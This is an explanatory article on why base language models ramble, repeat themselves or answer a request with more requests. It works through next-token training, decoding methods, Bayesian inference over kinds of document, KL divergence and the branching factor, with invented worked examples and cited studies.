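# Why base language models ramble, repeat and list questions when asked for a single answer

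## What does a base model do when it is asked for one answer?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict how a piece of text continues, not to hold a conversation or follow requests. The chatbots that most people know began as base models, which companies then trained further on example answers or human preferences to do what a prompt asks. The result is called an instruction-tuned model. Researchers still use base models directly. If someone types a question into a base model, it may not answer, or it may answer and then keep going.

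OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022) compares two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, produced four more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on people's example answers and rankings, gave one simple sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures.

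Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". This explains lists of requests well, since many webpages contain them, but it less obviously explains why base models also repeat one phrase endlessly, since few webpages do that.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the research paper behind the announcement, includes more outputs of this sort. Given a request in French for a story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests in French. Given a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it, GPT-3 wrote four options labelled A to D and chose none of them. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate this behaviour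 but did not select among the outputs. They report that GPT-3 answered the question about the program roughly half the time when given the same prompt.

Base models much newer than GPT-3 do the same. For the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), a group of faculty fellows ran Ministral-3-8B-Base, which the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025. It responded to the prompt "List three causes of World War I." with the kind of text that surrounds a question on a homework-help website. The output as printed includes who asked the question and when (November 2013), who updated the page five minutes later, a heading for answers and a link for adding one, but no cause of the war.

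Counts of how often this happens are scarce, but *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models and people anchor the meaning of abstract concepts, includes one. It gave base models an instruction with one worked example and asked for four properties. More than half of the outputs could not be parsed as four properties. Some of these were presumably on task but badly formatted, so the figure is not a clean rate of ignored requests. With three worked examples, two smaller models produced usable output, but the base versions of Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did not do so reliably.

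A base model that rambles can still produce the right answer. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested models of up to a trillion parameters, mostly on mathematics. To score a base model, they passed each output to a second, small language model, prompted to extract the first final answer and ignore any other questions and answers around it. With this scoring and no worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of a set of grade-school word problems in at least one of 20 attempts, and the base version of Kimi-K2 solved 98.9%.

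The instruction-tuned versions of those two models scored only 58% and 68%, but the comparison favored the base models. Munjal and colleagues made each base model begin its 20 attempts with different tokens, while they ran the instruction-tuned models at a setting that makes repeated attempts nearly identical. The safer conclusion is that a base model can often produce the right answer, along with text nobody requested.

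### Training on the next token

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a next-token distribution, which is a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these. For three tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

The upright bar means "given". This factorisation is exact for any probability distribution over texts, so a model that had every next-token distribution right would also have the distribution over whole documents right. Conversely, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, any distribution over documents fixes a distribution of continuations for every opening that those documents contain. A base model treats a prompt as such an opening.

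Training measures how wrong a model's predictions are with the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For example, if the model reads the three-token text "People went there" and gives "People" a probability of 0.1, "went" 0.5 and "there" 0.8, the negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 1.07. The model's probability for the whole text is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, and the negative logarithm of 0.04 is 3.22, the sum of those three values. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the training text. Training does this by adjusting the model's parameters a little at a time. Many models train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

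In the moon landing example, the model's behavior depends on which probabilities minimize the loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of the documents that open with a certain request continue with another request and 30% continue with an answer. If each continuation is treated as a single token, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives the answer a probability of 0.99, as a user would want, has an expected loss of 3.23, so training would push it away from answering. Cross-entropy has no term for usefulness, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the difference between two objectives, predicting the next token on a webpage and following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

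### From probabilities to text

A trained model outputs only a probability for each possible next token. To generate text, a program runs the model on the prompt, uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the program picks the end-of-text token, which marks the end of a document in training, or reaches a length limit. The person running the model chooses the rule for picking tokens, called the decoding method.

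Here is an invented distribution over only four candidates for the first token after the moon-landing prompt. "Explain" would start another request, "People" and "The" would start an answer, and "Posted" would start the sort of line a forum prints under a message.

| Next token | Sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding | Sampling at temperature 0.5 | Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
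| Explain | 0.50 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.526 |
| People | 0.30 | 0 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| The | 0.15 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.158 |
| Posted | 0.05 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |

Sampling at temperature 1 draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which here is "Explain".

Before a token is drawn, the program divides the model's score for each token by the temperature, then turns the scores into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared, which gives 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025. Dividing these by their sum, 0.365, gives the column in the table.

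Nucleus sampling removes the least probable tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because they found those low probabilities unreliable. The program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold p. With p = 0.9, "Explain" and "People" together reach only 0.80, so the program also keeps "The", which brings the total to 0.95, and removes "Posted". It then divides the three remaining probabilities by 0.95 so that they add up to 1 again.

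The user gets the beginning of an answer 45% of the time with sampling at temperature 1, 47% with nucleus sampling, 31% at temperature 0.5, and never with greedy decoding, even though the model is the same in all four cases. The choice of first token also affects what follows, because each token the program picks becomes part of the text that the model continues. Once the program picks "Explain", a list of requests becomes much more likely.

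### The failures, and a test for them

The examples so far are mostly *off-task continuations*, which are text that could plausibly follow the prompt in a document but does not carry out the request. Three other failures need explaining.

One is *running on*, where the answer arrives and the text doesn't stop. Lambert gives a case from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. After the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model correctly continued with George W. Bush, and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. (Lambert adds that base models are becoming more flexible, through better mixtures of training data and through midtraining, an extra stage late in the process.)

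The others are *drift*, where the text strays from its subject, and the *repetition loop*, where the same sequence of tokens keeps repeating. Holtzman and colleagues got both from GPT-2 Large with a single prompt, the start of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the unicorns became cattle, and then a professor made confused remarks about lunch and television reporters. With beam search, a method related to greedy decoding that keeps several high-probability candidate texts at once, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. The New Mexico group also saw loops in Ministral, at a temperature of 0.1.

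These four failures may have different causes. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether a perfect predictor, a model whose next-token distributions exactly match those of its training text, would fail in the same ways. Kalai and colleagues call this the optimal base model and note that it would require a prohibitively large amount of training data. We can still reason about how it would behave.

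A perfect predictor sampled at temperature 1 would produce each continuation of a prompt exactly as often as it occurs in the documents. If it would show a given failure about as often as the real model does, the model is imitating the documents accurately, and better prediction will not remove the failure. If it would not, either the real model's probabilities are wrong or the decoding method has distorted them. The table shows how decoding can distort correct probabilities. Even if the model's probabilities in the first column matched the true frequencies in human text, greedy decoding would never begin an answer, though 45% of the documents do.

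The test has to measure how often something happens. Human writing contains nearly everything, including song choruses and spam pages that repeat a line fifty times, so almost any output would pass a test of whether a person could have written it. This limits what single examples can show. The New Mexico group ran each prompt three times at temperature 0.1, and at that setting the invented distribution above would yield "Explain" 99.4% of the time instead of 50%. The homework page is therefore good evidence of which continuation Ministral favours, but poor evidence of how much probability the model gives it.

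A model that passes the test can still produce bad text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on language models, explains that real training data contain noise, which a perfect predictor would reproduce in proportion. If all the training text were clean, any probability that a model gave to bad text would be the model's error.

A good share of the prompts people type presumably don't match the start of any document in the training data, so there are no continuations to count. The model's output then has to be compared with the wider body of human writing from which the training text is a sample, which means judging what such writing would probably look like. This seems fairly easy for the moon-landing prompt, since a bare instruction looks a lot like an item from a list of instructions. It is much harder to think of a news story that continues by repeating the name of one university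 until the page ends.

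## Why does it reply to a question with more questions?

A bare request such as the one about the moon landing could be an item on a worksheet, the first post in a forum thread, or the heading of a page that explains the moon landing to children. A person who gets it in a message knows that the sender wants an explanation, but a base model has only the words, and documents containing those words continue in different ways.

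*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) gives the usual explanation, that a base model may respond to a question with more questions because its training data may contain lists of questions. This is correct but incomplete. Lists of questions are presumably a small part of what people write, so it isn't obvious why they should matter so much, or why GPT-3 wrote four extra requests instead of one.

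### Which document is this?

Sort the training documents into kinds, such as exercise sheets, forum threads and encyclopedia entries. The probability that a perfect predictor gives to a continuation is then an average over the kinds:

P(continuation | prompt) = sum over kinds of P(continuation | kind, prompt) × P(kind | prompt)

The first factor is the share of documents of one kind, among those that open with the prompt, that go on in this way. The second is the weight of that kind, and the weights add up to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives their sizes (∝ means "is proportional to"):

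P(kind | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | kind) × P(kind)

The weight a base model gives a kind of document depends on how common that kind is and how likely it is to open with the prompt. If news stories are a hundred times as common as exercise sheets but ten thousand times less likely to open with a bare question, they get a hundredth of the weight that exercise sheets do. Lists of questions can therefore dominate the model's response to a question even though they make up very little of its training text.

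This holds whether or not a perfect predictor contains a catalogue of document types, because the average is an identity, true of any collection of text however it is sorted. For a real model it is only an approximation, and we need experiments to find out how close it is.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same average to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In the paper's illustration, the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt is unlikely text, because ordinary biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. But it still fits biographies better than most other kinds of text, and in biographies a nationality often follows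 a name.

They proved a version of this for artificial documents. Each document has a hidden concept, which sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. If a predictor fits such documents exactly, the weight it gives each wrong concept, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. This holds as long as each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

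Xie and colleagues trained small neural networks on such documents. The networks learned from examples in their prompts, and the hidden concepts in the training text were crucial to that learning. This is decent evidence that next-token training can produce something like document inference, but weaker evidence about large models trained on web text, which a hidden Markov model did not generate. Even in the artificial setting, larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same training loss, which a theory about the training text alone does not explain. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses the formula, an average over hidden concepts, and extends it to steering, in which researchers alter a model's internal activity directly.

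### How one extra question becomes a list

This invented example has three kinds of document. The first column of numbers shows the weight the model gives each kind after reading a bare question. The next two show the chance that an answer follows and the chance that another question follows in that kind of document.

| Kind of document | Weight | Answer next | Another question next | Weight after another question | Weight after "Answer:" |
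|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise list | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.933 | 0.036 |
| Forum post | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.107 |
| Answered question | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.857 |

The chance of an answer is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 27.5%. The chance of another question, calculated the same way, is 50.9%. The remaining 21.6% is the chance of other text, such as a forum user explaining why they want to know.

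If the program samples another question, the model's input then contains two questions in a row, which fits an exercise list far better than the other two possibilities. Multiplying each old weight by the chance of another question gives 0.475, 0.03 and 0.004. Dividing these by their sum, 0.509, gives the new weights, and the weight on "exercise list" rises from 50% to 93%.

If the chances within each kind stay the same, the next item is a third question 89% of the time and an answer only 4% of the time. The probability of four extra questions in a row, as in GPT-3's response about the moon landing, is 41%. If the weights stayed fixed and each step had a 50.9% chance of producing a question, the probability would be 7%. So most of the tendency to produce whole lists comes from the change in the weights, and the first sampled question causes most of that change.

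Each extra question the model writes multiplies the odds that the text is an exercise list rather than an answered question by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Xie and colleagues describe the same exponential selection, but here the evidence comes from the model's own output.

The program treats text it drew at random as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this problem self-delusion and illustrates it with a game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows the arrangement always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew beforehand.

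The model assigns the correct probabilities when it predicts the expert. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. When the model chooses the box itself, it picks one at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because the opened box had the prize in it in all the records. The correct probability is one half, since a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

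Ortega and colleagues show that the error disappears if the calculation treats the model's own choices as outside interventions, which don't change the probabilities of the two arrangements. In the example with the exercise list, the weights would stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the program sampled another question, and the chance of an answer at the next step would still be 27.5% instead of 4%.

The usual calculation gives the right new weights for predicting documents, because a text with two questions in a row is more likely to be an exercise list. If the weights stayed fixed, the program would write documents that hardly anyone writes, part worksheet and part forum thread. But the new weights are wrong as a guide to what the user wants, since the user's purpose does not change when the program draws a random number.

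Sampling with the changing weights gives the same distribution of texts as choosing a kind of document at random, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and then writing a whole document of that kind. A perfect predictor would therefore produce an exercise list in half of its attempts, giving the user more questions instead of an answer, and would still pass the test set out earlier.

Training on a model's own output seems to weaken the effect. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) used a game in which the player opens a padlock by entering a 15-bit code, of which ten bits never change and five are random. The model learned from the games of an expert who knew the whole code and got it right on the first try, so it could learn the ten fixed bits but not the five random ones. Further training on the model's own games, in which guesses can fail, reduced the effect. Base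 models normally get no such training. They learn from text whose writers mostly knew what sort of document they were writing.

The weights can also shift towards an answer. Suppose the user adds "Answer:" after the question, and that this label follows a question in 1% of exercise lists, 5% of forum posts and 60% of answered questions (these figures are also invented). The same calculation gives the weights in the last column of the table, with 86% on "answered question". Even if the label didn't change the chance of an answer within each kind of document, the overall chance would rise from 27.5% to 84%. It would not reach 100%, partly because some worksheets print "Answer:" and leave a blank line for the pupil.

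### Completion traps

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, ran into this problem while measuring how varied the outputs of language models are. They call the cases "completion traps", in which a base model continues the prompt as an unfinished text or stops because the text looks complete. One of their prompts asks for an original and creative solution to a problem. Clara, a student preparing for medical school, has a part-time job and a full load of classes, and she doesn't know what to do. Three base models continued it as follows:

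- Llama-3.1-8B added a question, asking how Clara can decide what steps to take.
- Gemma-3-12B added grading notes. They offer partial credit for ideas that might just work and mention that creativity will count.
- Qwen3-8B wrote a fragment about an approach for enticing donors, which ends in a colon with nothing after it.

Llama's question would suit the end of a textbook case study, and Gemma's notes would suit an exam paper. Both models continued Clara's story as if a teacher had printed it for a class, just as Ministral continued the New Mexico group's question about the First World War as if it were on a homework website. Qwen's fragment is harder to explain this way because, although it has the form of an exercise, donors have no obvious connection with an overworked student. A perfect predictor would presumably write something like Llama's or Gemma's text fairly often and something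 like Qwen's rarely, so Qwen's may simply be a prediction error.

Cheng and colleagues used better sampling conditions than those behind the homework page. They sampled at temperature 1 from the 100 most probable tokens at each step, so the outputs should closely follow the models' own probabilities. They drew 100 outputs for each of 100 prompts per task, but they printed only one output per model for Clara's problem and reported only that base models "frequently" fall into the traps when asked for stories. The examples show what kinds of document the models continue, but not how probable each kind is.

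Very small details of a prompt can have large effects, even when they don't change the request for a human reader. Some of the coding prompts ended with the row of marks that closes a block of code on a webpage, and base models often returned nothing in response. Cheng and colleagues think this is probably because those marks often come at the end of a document in the training text. They deleted the marks from the prompts to get usable answers.

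The instruction-tuned versions of these models made the opposite mistake. When Cheng and colleagues gave them an unfinished sentence to complete, formatted as a chat message, the models often treated it as the start of a conversation instead of continuing it. They commented on the scene, offered to say more about it, or asked what the user wanted.

### Authors and characters

A prompt's unstated context can be described by who is writing as well as by the kind of document. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling these models simulators. As Scott Alexander retells it in *janus simulators* (2023), GPT determines how texts play out much as physics determines how events play out from a starting point. On this view, asking whether GPT tries to answer questions is a little like asking whether physics does. If the text contains someone who tries to answer, an answer is likely.

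Alexander repeats a story from janus about a user who asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. If the story is typical, the first answer showed how a text containing that question would probably continue, not the limit of what the model could do. Many such texts contain poor answers. Even when a model answers a question instead of listing more, the quality of the answer depends on who seems to be giving it.

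Marks, Lindsey and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), though they say it did not originate with them. They compare a base model to an author who has to work out the psychology of the characters in a story. In one example, the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Similarly, predicting the next post in a forum thread means predicting the person who writes it. According to the paper, later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

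An answer usually comes from someone other than the person who asked the question. A bare question doesn't mark a change of speaker, so the most natural next sentence is often from the same person. For example, a teacher who has written one question writes another, and a forum user adds some background.

Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully trained assistant, a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with a short block of settings from the end of a Jupyter notebook, a type of file that mixes code and text, apparently because the request was most likely to appear in a programmer's file. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar even within the chat format. When a user sent only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, the model responded with many lines of a Python script.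 These examples suggest that document inference can still determine the response after much further training, so it is unsurprising that it does so in a base model.

According to Marks and colleagues, Lu and others (2025) found a pattern of activity inside language models that distinguishes assistant-like speakers from other characters. The same pattern exists in the base versions of those models, where it seems to represent assistant-like human characters.

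Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Their doubts are mainly about whether the character explains all of an assistant's goal-directed behavior or the network has some agency of its own. The possibilities they describe range from the network being only an engine running a simulation to the network playing the Assistant for its own purposes.

One experiment is evidence against the idea that a trained assistant is still a pure predictor. In the text given to the model, a user flips a coin to choose between an easy probability problem and a script for poisoning a city's water supply, and the text stops before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the experiment, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

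For base models, then, the account has less to explain away about goals, but it has a different weakness. Models make mistakes that people rarely make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is portraying a human-like character badly, as an author with gaps in their knowledge might. This is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test, since one could attribute almost any strange output to bad portrayal. The account also covers fewer of the off-task continuations in this section than the one about documents does, because some of them have no character speaking, such as the settings of a Jupyter notebook or the "last updated" line on a homework page.

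### Is the prompt at fault?

One could object that nothing is wrong with the model. It continues documents, and a bare question is a poor opening for one. Patel points out that almost any request can be rewritten as the beginning of a document. "Write me a 1000 word essay on" some subject becomes "This is a 1000 word essay on" that subject, and a good base model will carry on from there. Similarly, Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion has little effect when the observed text is rich enough to identify the task. In the worked example, if the prompt left no doubt about the kind of document, a stray question would not change the model's estimate of what kind it was.

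In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition mathematics questions, first on their own and then inside each of two templates, which are fixed pieces of text that surround the question. One template describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant reasons about it and answers. The other uses a chat format and asks for step-by-step reasoning. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each response tried to answer the question, correctly or not, or continued the text.

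The objection is well supported for Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models, which all answered more often inside the conversation template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the largest of the six models, answered bare questions least often, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a nearly pure base model. Its parameters were the same in every condition and only the surrounding text changed, so it already had the ability to answer.

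The three Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, attempted an answer to 100% of the bare questions, with no template, so a bare question is not a bad prompt for every model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in the training data. The developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer pairs from chat models during its pretraining, and may have joined each question directly to its answer. In the worked example, this would raise the weight on "answered question" before anyone wrote a prompt.

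That explanation is still a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama model on questions joined to their answers, but they used it to study reinforcement learning, a later form of training that rewards correct answers, and did not report how often it answered bare questions. The judge also checked only whether a response had the form of an answer, and all the questions were mathematical. A model could answer every one of them and still produce grading notes when asked for a story.

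The templates also did not help every model. Across five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved an average of 38.2% with no template, 26.5% with the chat-format template, and almost none with the conversation template that helped Llama and DeepSeek. So no prompt is good for all base models. A prompt is good if it resembles documents in the particular model's training text that contain what the user wants.

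The objection is therefore about half right, because both factors in Bayes' rule affect the weights. The user controls how well the prompt fits each kind of document, while the developer controls how common each kind is in the training text. A user who knows the training text can often find an opening that makes an answer likely, but most users don't know it and have no reason to expect that a closing code mark will produce an empty reply. Finding a kind of document that contains answers also isn't enough. A page of quiz questions with solutions fits "Answer:" very well, but on such a page the next question comes right after the answer.

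## How wide is the range of text it is trying to cover?

Even when the kind of document is clear, most of its text is still open. People explain the moon landing to children in one sentence or in ten, well or badly, with jokes, mistakes and links to a shop, and a base model learns to predict all of it. A common explanation of rambling therefore starts from the breadth of human writing. It has four steps:

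1. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving a very low probability to text that occurs.
2. The text that occurs is varied, and much of it is poor or has nothing to do with a given request.
3. To get a low loss, a model must therefore spread its probability over a wide range of continuations, including poor and irrelevant ones.
4. A sampled output is one draw from that range, not the best answer available.

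The reasoning is sound, but it can confuse two kinds of breadth. Some of the breadth in a model's predictions comes from the variety of the text itself, and a perfect predictor would have it too. The rest is error, meaning probability the model gives to text that hardly anyone would write.

### The price of leaving text out

Suppose that 5% of the documents that open with a certain prompt continue with spam, and treat each continuation as a single outcome. One model gives spam a total probability of one in a million and gets everything else in the right proportions. Its expected loss is 0.49 above the minimum. Another model puts 5% of its probability on gibberish that never occurs and divides the rest in the right proportions, spam included. Its expected loss is 0.05 above the minimum.

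Leaving out the spam raises the loss about ten times as much as adding the gibberish does, although most users would prefer the model that leaves out the spam. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out more generally that the standard loss only weakly penalizes a model for producing text that people would never write. The penalty for missing text that people do write has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the model gives that text a probability of zero.

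Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, name three causes of the mismatch between imitating human text and producing good text:

- The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym.
- It encourages the model to give probability to all the human examples, including the low-quality ones.
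- When the model generates text, its input can differ from anything in its training, which can make the output worse.

The point about low-quality examples is a short version of the breadth argument, and the study's results support it. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and people compared the models' summaries with ones the posts' authors had written. A perfect predictor of the authors' summaries, sampled at temperature 1, would win half of these comparisons because its summaries would be equally good on average. A model trained only to predict the authors' summaries won 43%, while a model a tenth of its size, trained further on people's preferences, won 61%.

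With sampling alone, better prediction could therefore have raised the imitator from 43% to only about 50%. The quality ratings show the same ceiling. People gave the top score to 23% of the authors' summaries, 20% of those from a 6.7-billion-parameter imitator, and 45% of those from a preference-trained model of the same size. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length explains only about a third of the gap at this size.

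The imitators' scores come from greedy decoding, so they don't measure imitation alone. Stiennon and colleagues chose greedy decoding because it gave better summaries than higher temperatures or nucleus sampling. This supports the last step of the argument, at least for short summaries, because randomly sampled outputs were worse than the greedy outputs of the same model.

### Coverage and concentration

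The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the result depends on the direction. If P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's distribution, the two directions are:

Forward: KL(P‖Q) = sum over texts x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Reverse: KL(Q‖P) = sum over texts x of Q(x) × ln(Q(x) / P(x))

The cross-entropy loss equals the forward divergence plus the entropy of the text. No model can change that entropy, so lowering the loss means lowering the forward divergence. The forward divergence is an average over the texts people write, so it becomes large when the model gives some of them very little probability. The reverse divergence is an average over the texts the model writes, and it becomes large when the model writes texts that people hardly ever would.

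Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argues that the reverse divergence is closer to how people judge a model's output, which is by looking at samples and asking whether each one is plausible. Plausibility alone would favor a model that always produces the single most likely text, but the reverse divergence also contains a term that rewards variety.

Huszár illustrates the difference with a distribution that has two peaks and a model that can represent only one. Here is a version with invented numbers. A prompt can be followed by a list of more requests, an answer, or a muddle halfway between them, which occurs in one document in a thousand. The model is too simple to represent a dip in the middle, so it has to give the muddle at least as much probability as the less likely of the other two. Of the distributions this model can represent, the "broad" one has the lowest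 forward divergence and the "concentrated" one has the lowest reverse divergence.

| | More requests | Muddle | Answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.600 | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| Concentrated model | 0.938 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Standard training would lead to the broad model, which covers both peaks but produces a muddle in one out of five outputs. The concentrated model produces few muddles because it barely covers the smaller peak.

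But the answer is the smaller peak. The reverse divergence favors the most common kind of text, which may not be the most useful, so a user who wanted an answer would be worse off with the concentrated model. Concentration helps only if something also moves the main peak to the answer.

Both divergences are zero when the model matches the text exactly, so the direction makes no difference to a perfect predictor. Huszár points out that the two lead to different errors when a model can't fit the text. A perfect predictor here would still write more requests 60% of the time because of the breadth of the text, but it would almost never write a muddle, so nearly all the muddles come from the model's error.

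Zhang and colleagues tested how much the direction matters in practice by training versions of GPT-2 on three kinds of English text, using either the standard loss or a mixture of it and an approximation to the reverse cross-entropy. With plain sampling, people preferred text from the models trained with the mixture. When the researchers carefully tuned nucleus sampling for each model, the outputs were of similar quality. This suggests that much of the problem with the plain samples was excess spread, and that cutting off the least probable tokens removes much of that spread.

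They also found that GPT-2 gave human text a higher probability, on average, than its own samples. For a perfect predictor, the two averages would be equal. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so the difference is presumably smaller in newer models.

### How many continuations are plausible?

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure the spread with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

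branching factor = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's whole output after a prompt, in nats, and N is the number of tokens. A branching factor of 6 means that the model is as uncertain at a typical step as someone guessing the roll of a fair die. The invented distribution over "Explain", "People", "The" and "Posted" has an entropy of 1.14 nats, which gives a branching factor of 3.1 rather than 4 because the four candidates are not equally likely. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 reduces it to 2.7.

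Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, from base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks included exam questions, news and stories. A base model's branching factor was typically two to five times that of its tuned version. The gap was widest at the start of the output, where tuning could reduce the branching factor from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion equally likely openings and the tuned model about six. For the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor much more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

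The branching factor is a limited measure of rambling. It counts tokens, so "film" and "movie" are separate branches even when they mean the same thing. Raw values are hard to compare between model families because they depend on how each family divides text into tokens, and estimates from a limited number of samples are too low. Most importantly for the test used here, a perfect predictor of varied text would also have a high branching factor, so the value of 12 shows that the base model's spread is wide but not whether it is too wide.

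The branching factor also tends to fall as an output gets longer, in base and tuned models alike. This may be because the early tokens show what kind of document the text is, as in the example of the exercise list, but the branching factor also falls when the prompt is a string of random characters, which suggests no obvious kind of document. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue, the branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude, without offering a mechanism, that models narrow their predictions as they process their own output, and that tuning lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

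### What the spread costs

Loosening the sampling gives a better indication of whether the spread does harm. Yang and colleagues gave models science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, no tokens removed |
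|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0 | 72.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, tuned | 78.5 | 77.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0 | 47.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 63.0 | 57.5 | 50.5 |

With the tightest sampling, the two 70B models perform equally well, within the margin of error. With the loosest, the base model loses 14.5 points and the tuned model 2.6. The base model's parameters are the same in all three columns, so its loss comes entirely from sampling more loosely from its distribution. This is probably the best evidence that a model can have the right answer and still fail to give it in a single sample.

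Many of the lost points seem to come from sampling the least probable tokens. At temperature 1, removing these tokens with nucleus sampling recovers 8.5 of the 14.5 points. Faithful imitation of the training text is unlikely to explain the loss. A document that contains five correct solutions would presumably go on to a correct sixth, so a perfect predictor should lose very little when sampling becomes more random.

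Tuning and size both limit how much of its score a model loses. The tuned 8B model loses 20% between the first column and the last, slightly more than the 70B base model's 19%. Its distribution is narrower than its own base model's, but what remains is less reliable than in a larger model.

### Is the narrow path already there?

Instruction tuning could narrow a model's output by teaching it new ways to continue a text, or by steering it toward continuations the base model already had. Yang and colleagues favor the second explanation. They think tuned models begin with words such as "Sure", which lead to text with a low branching factor (few plausible next words at each step) even in the base model.

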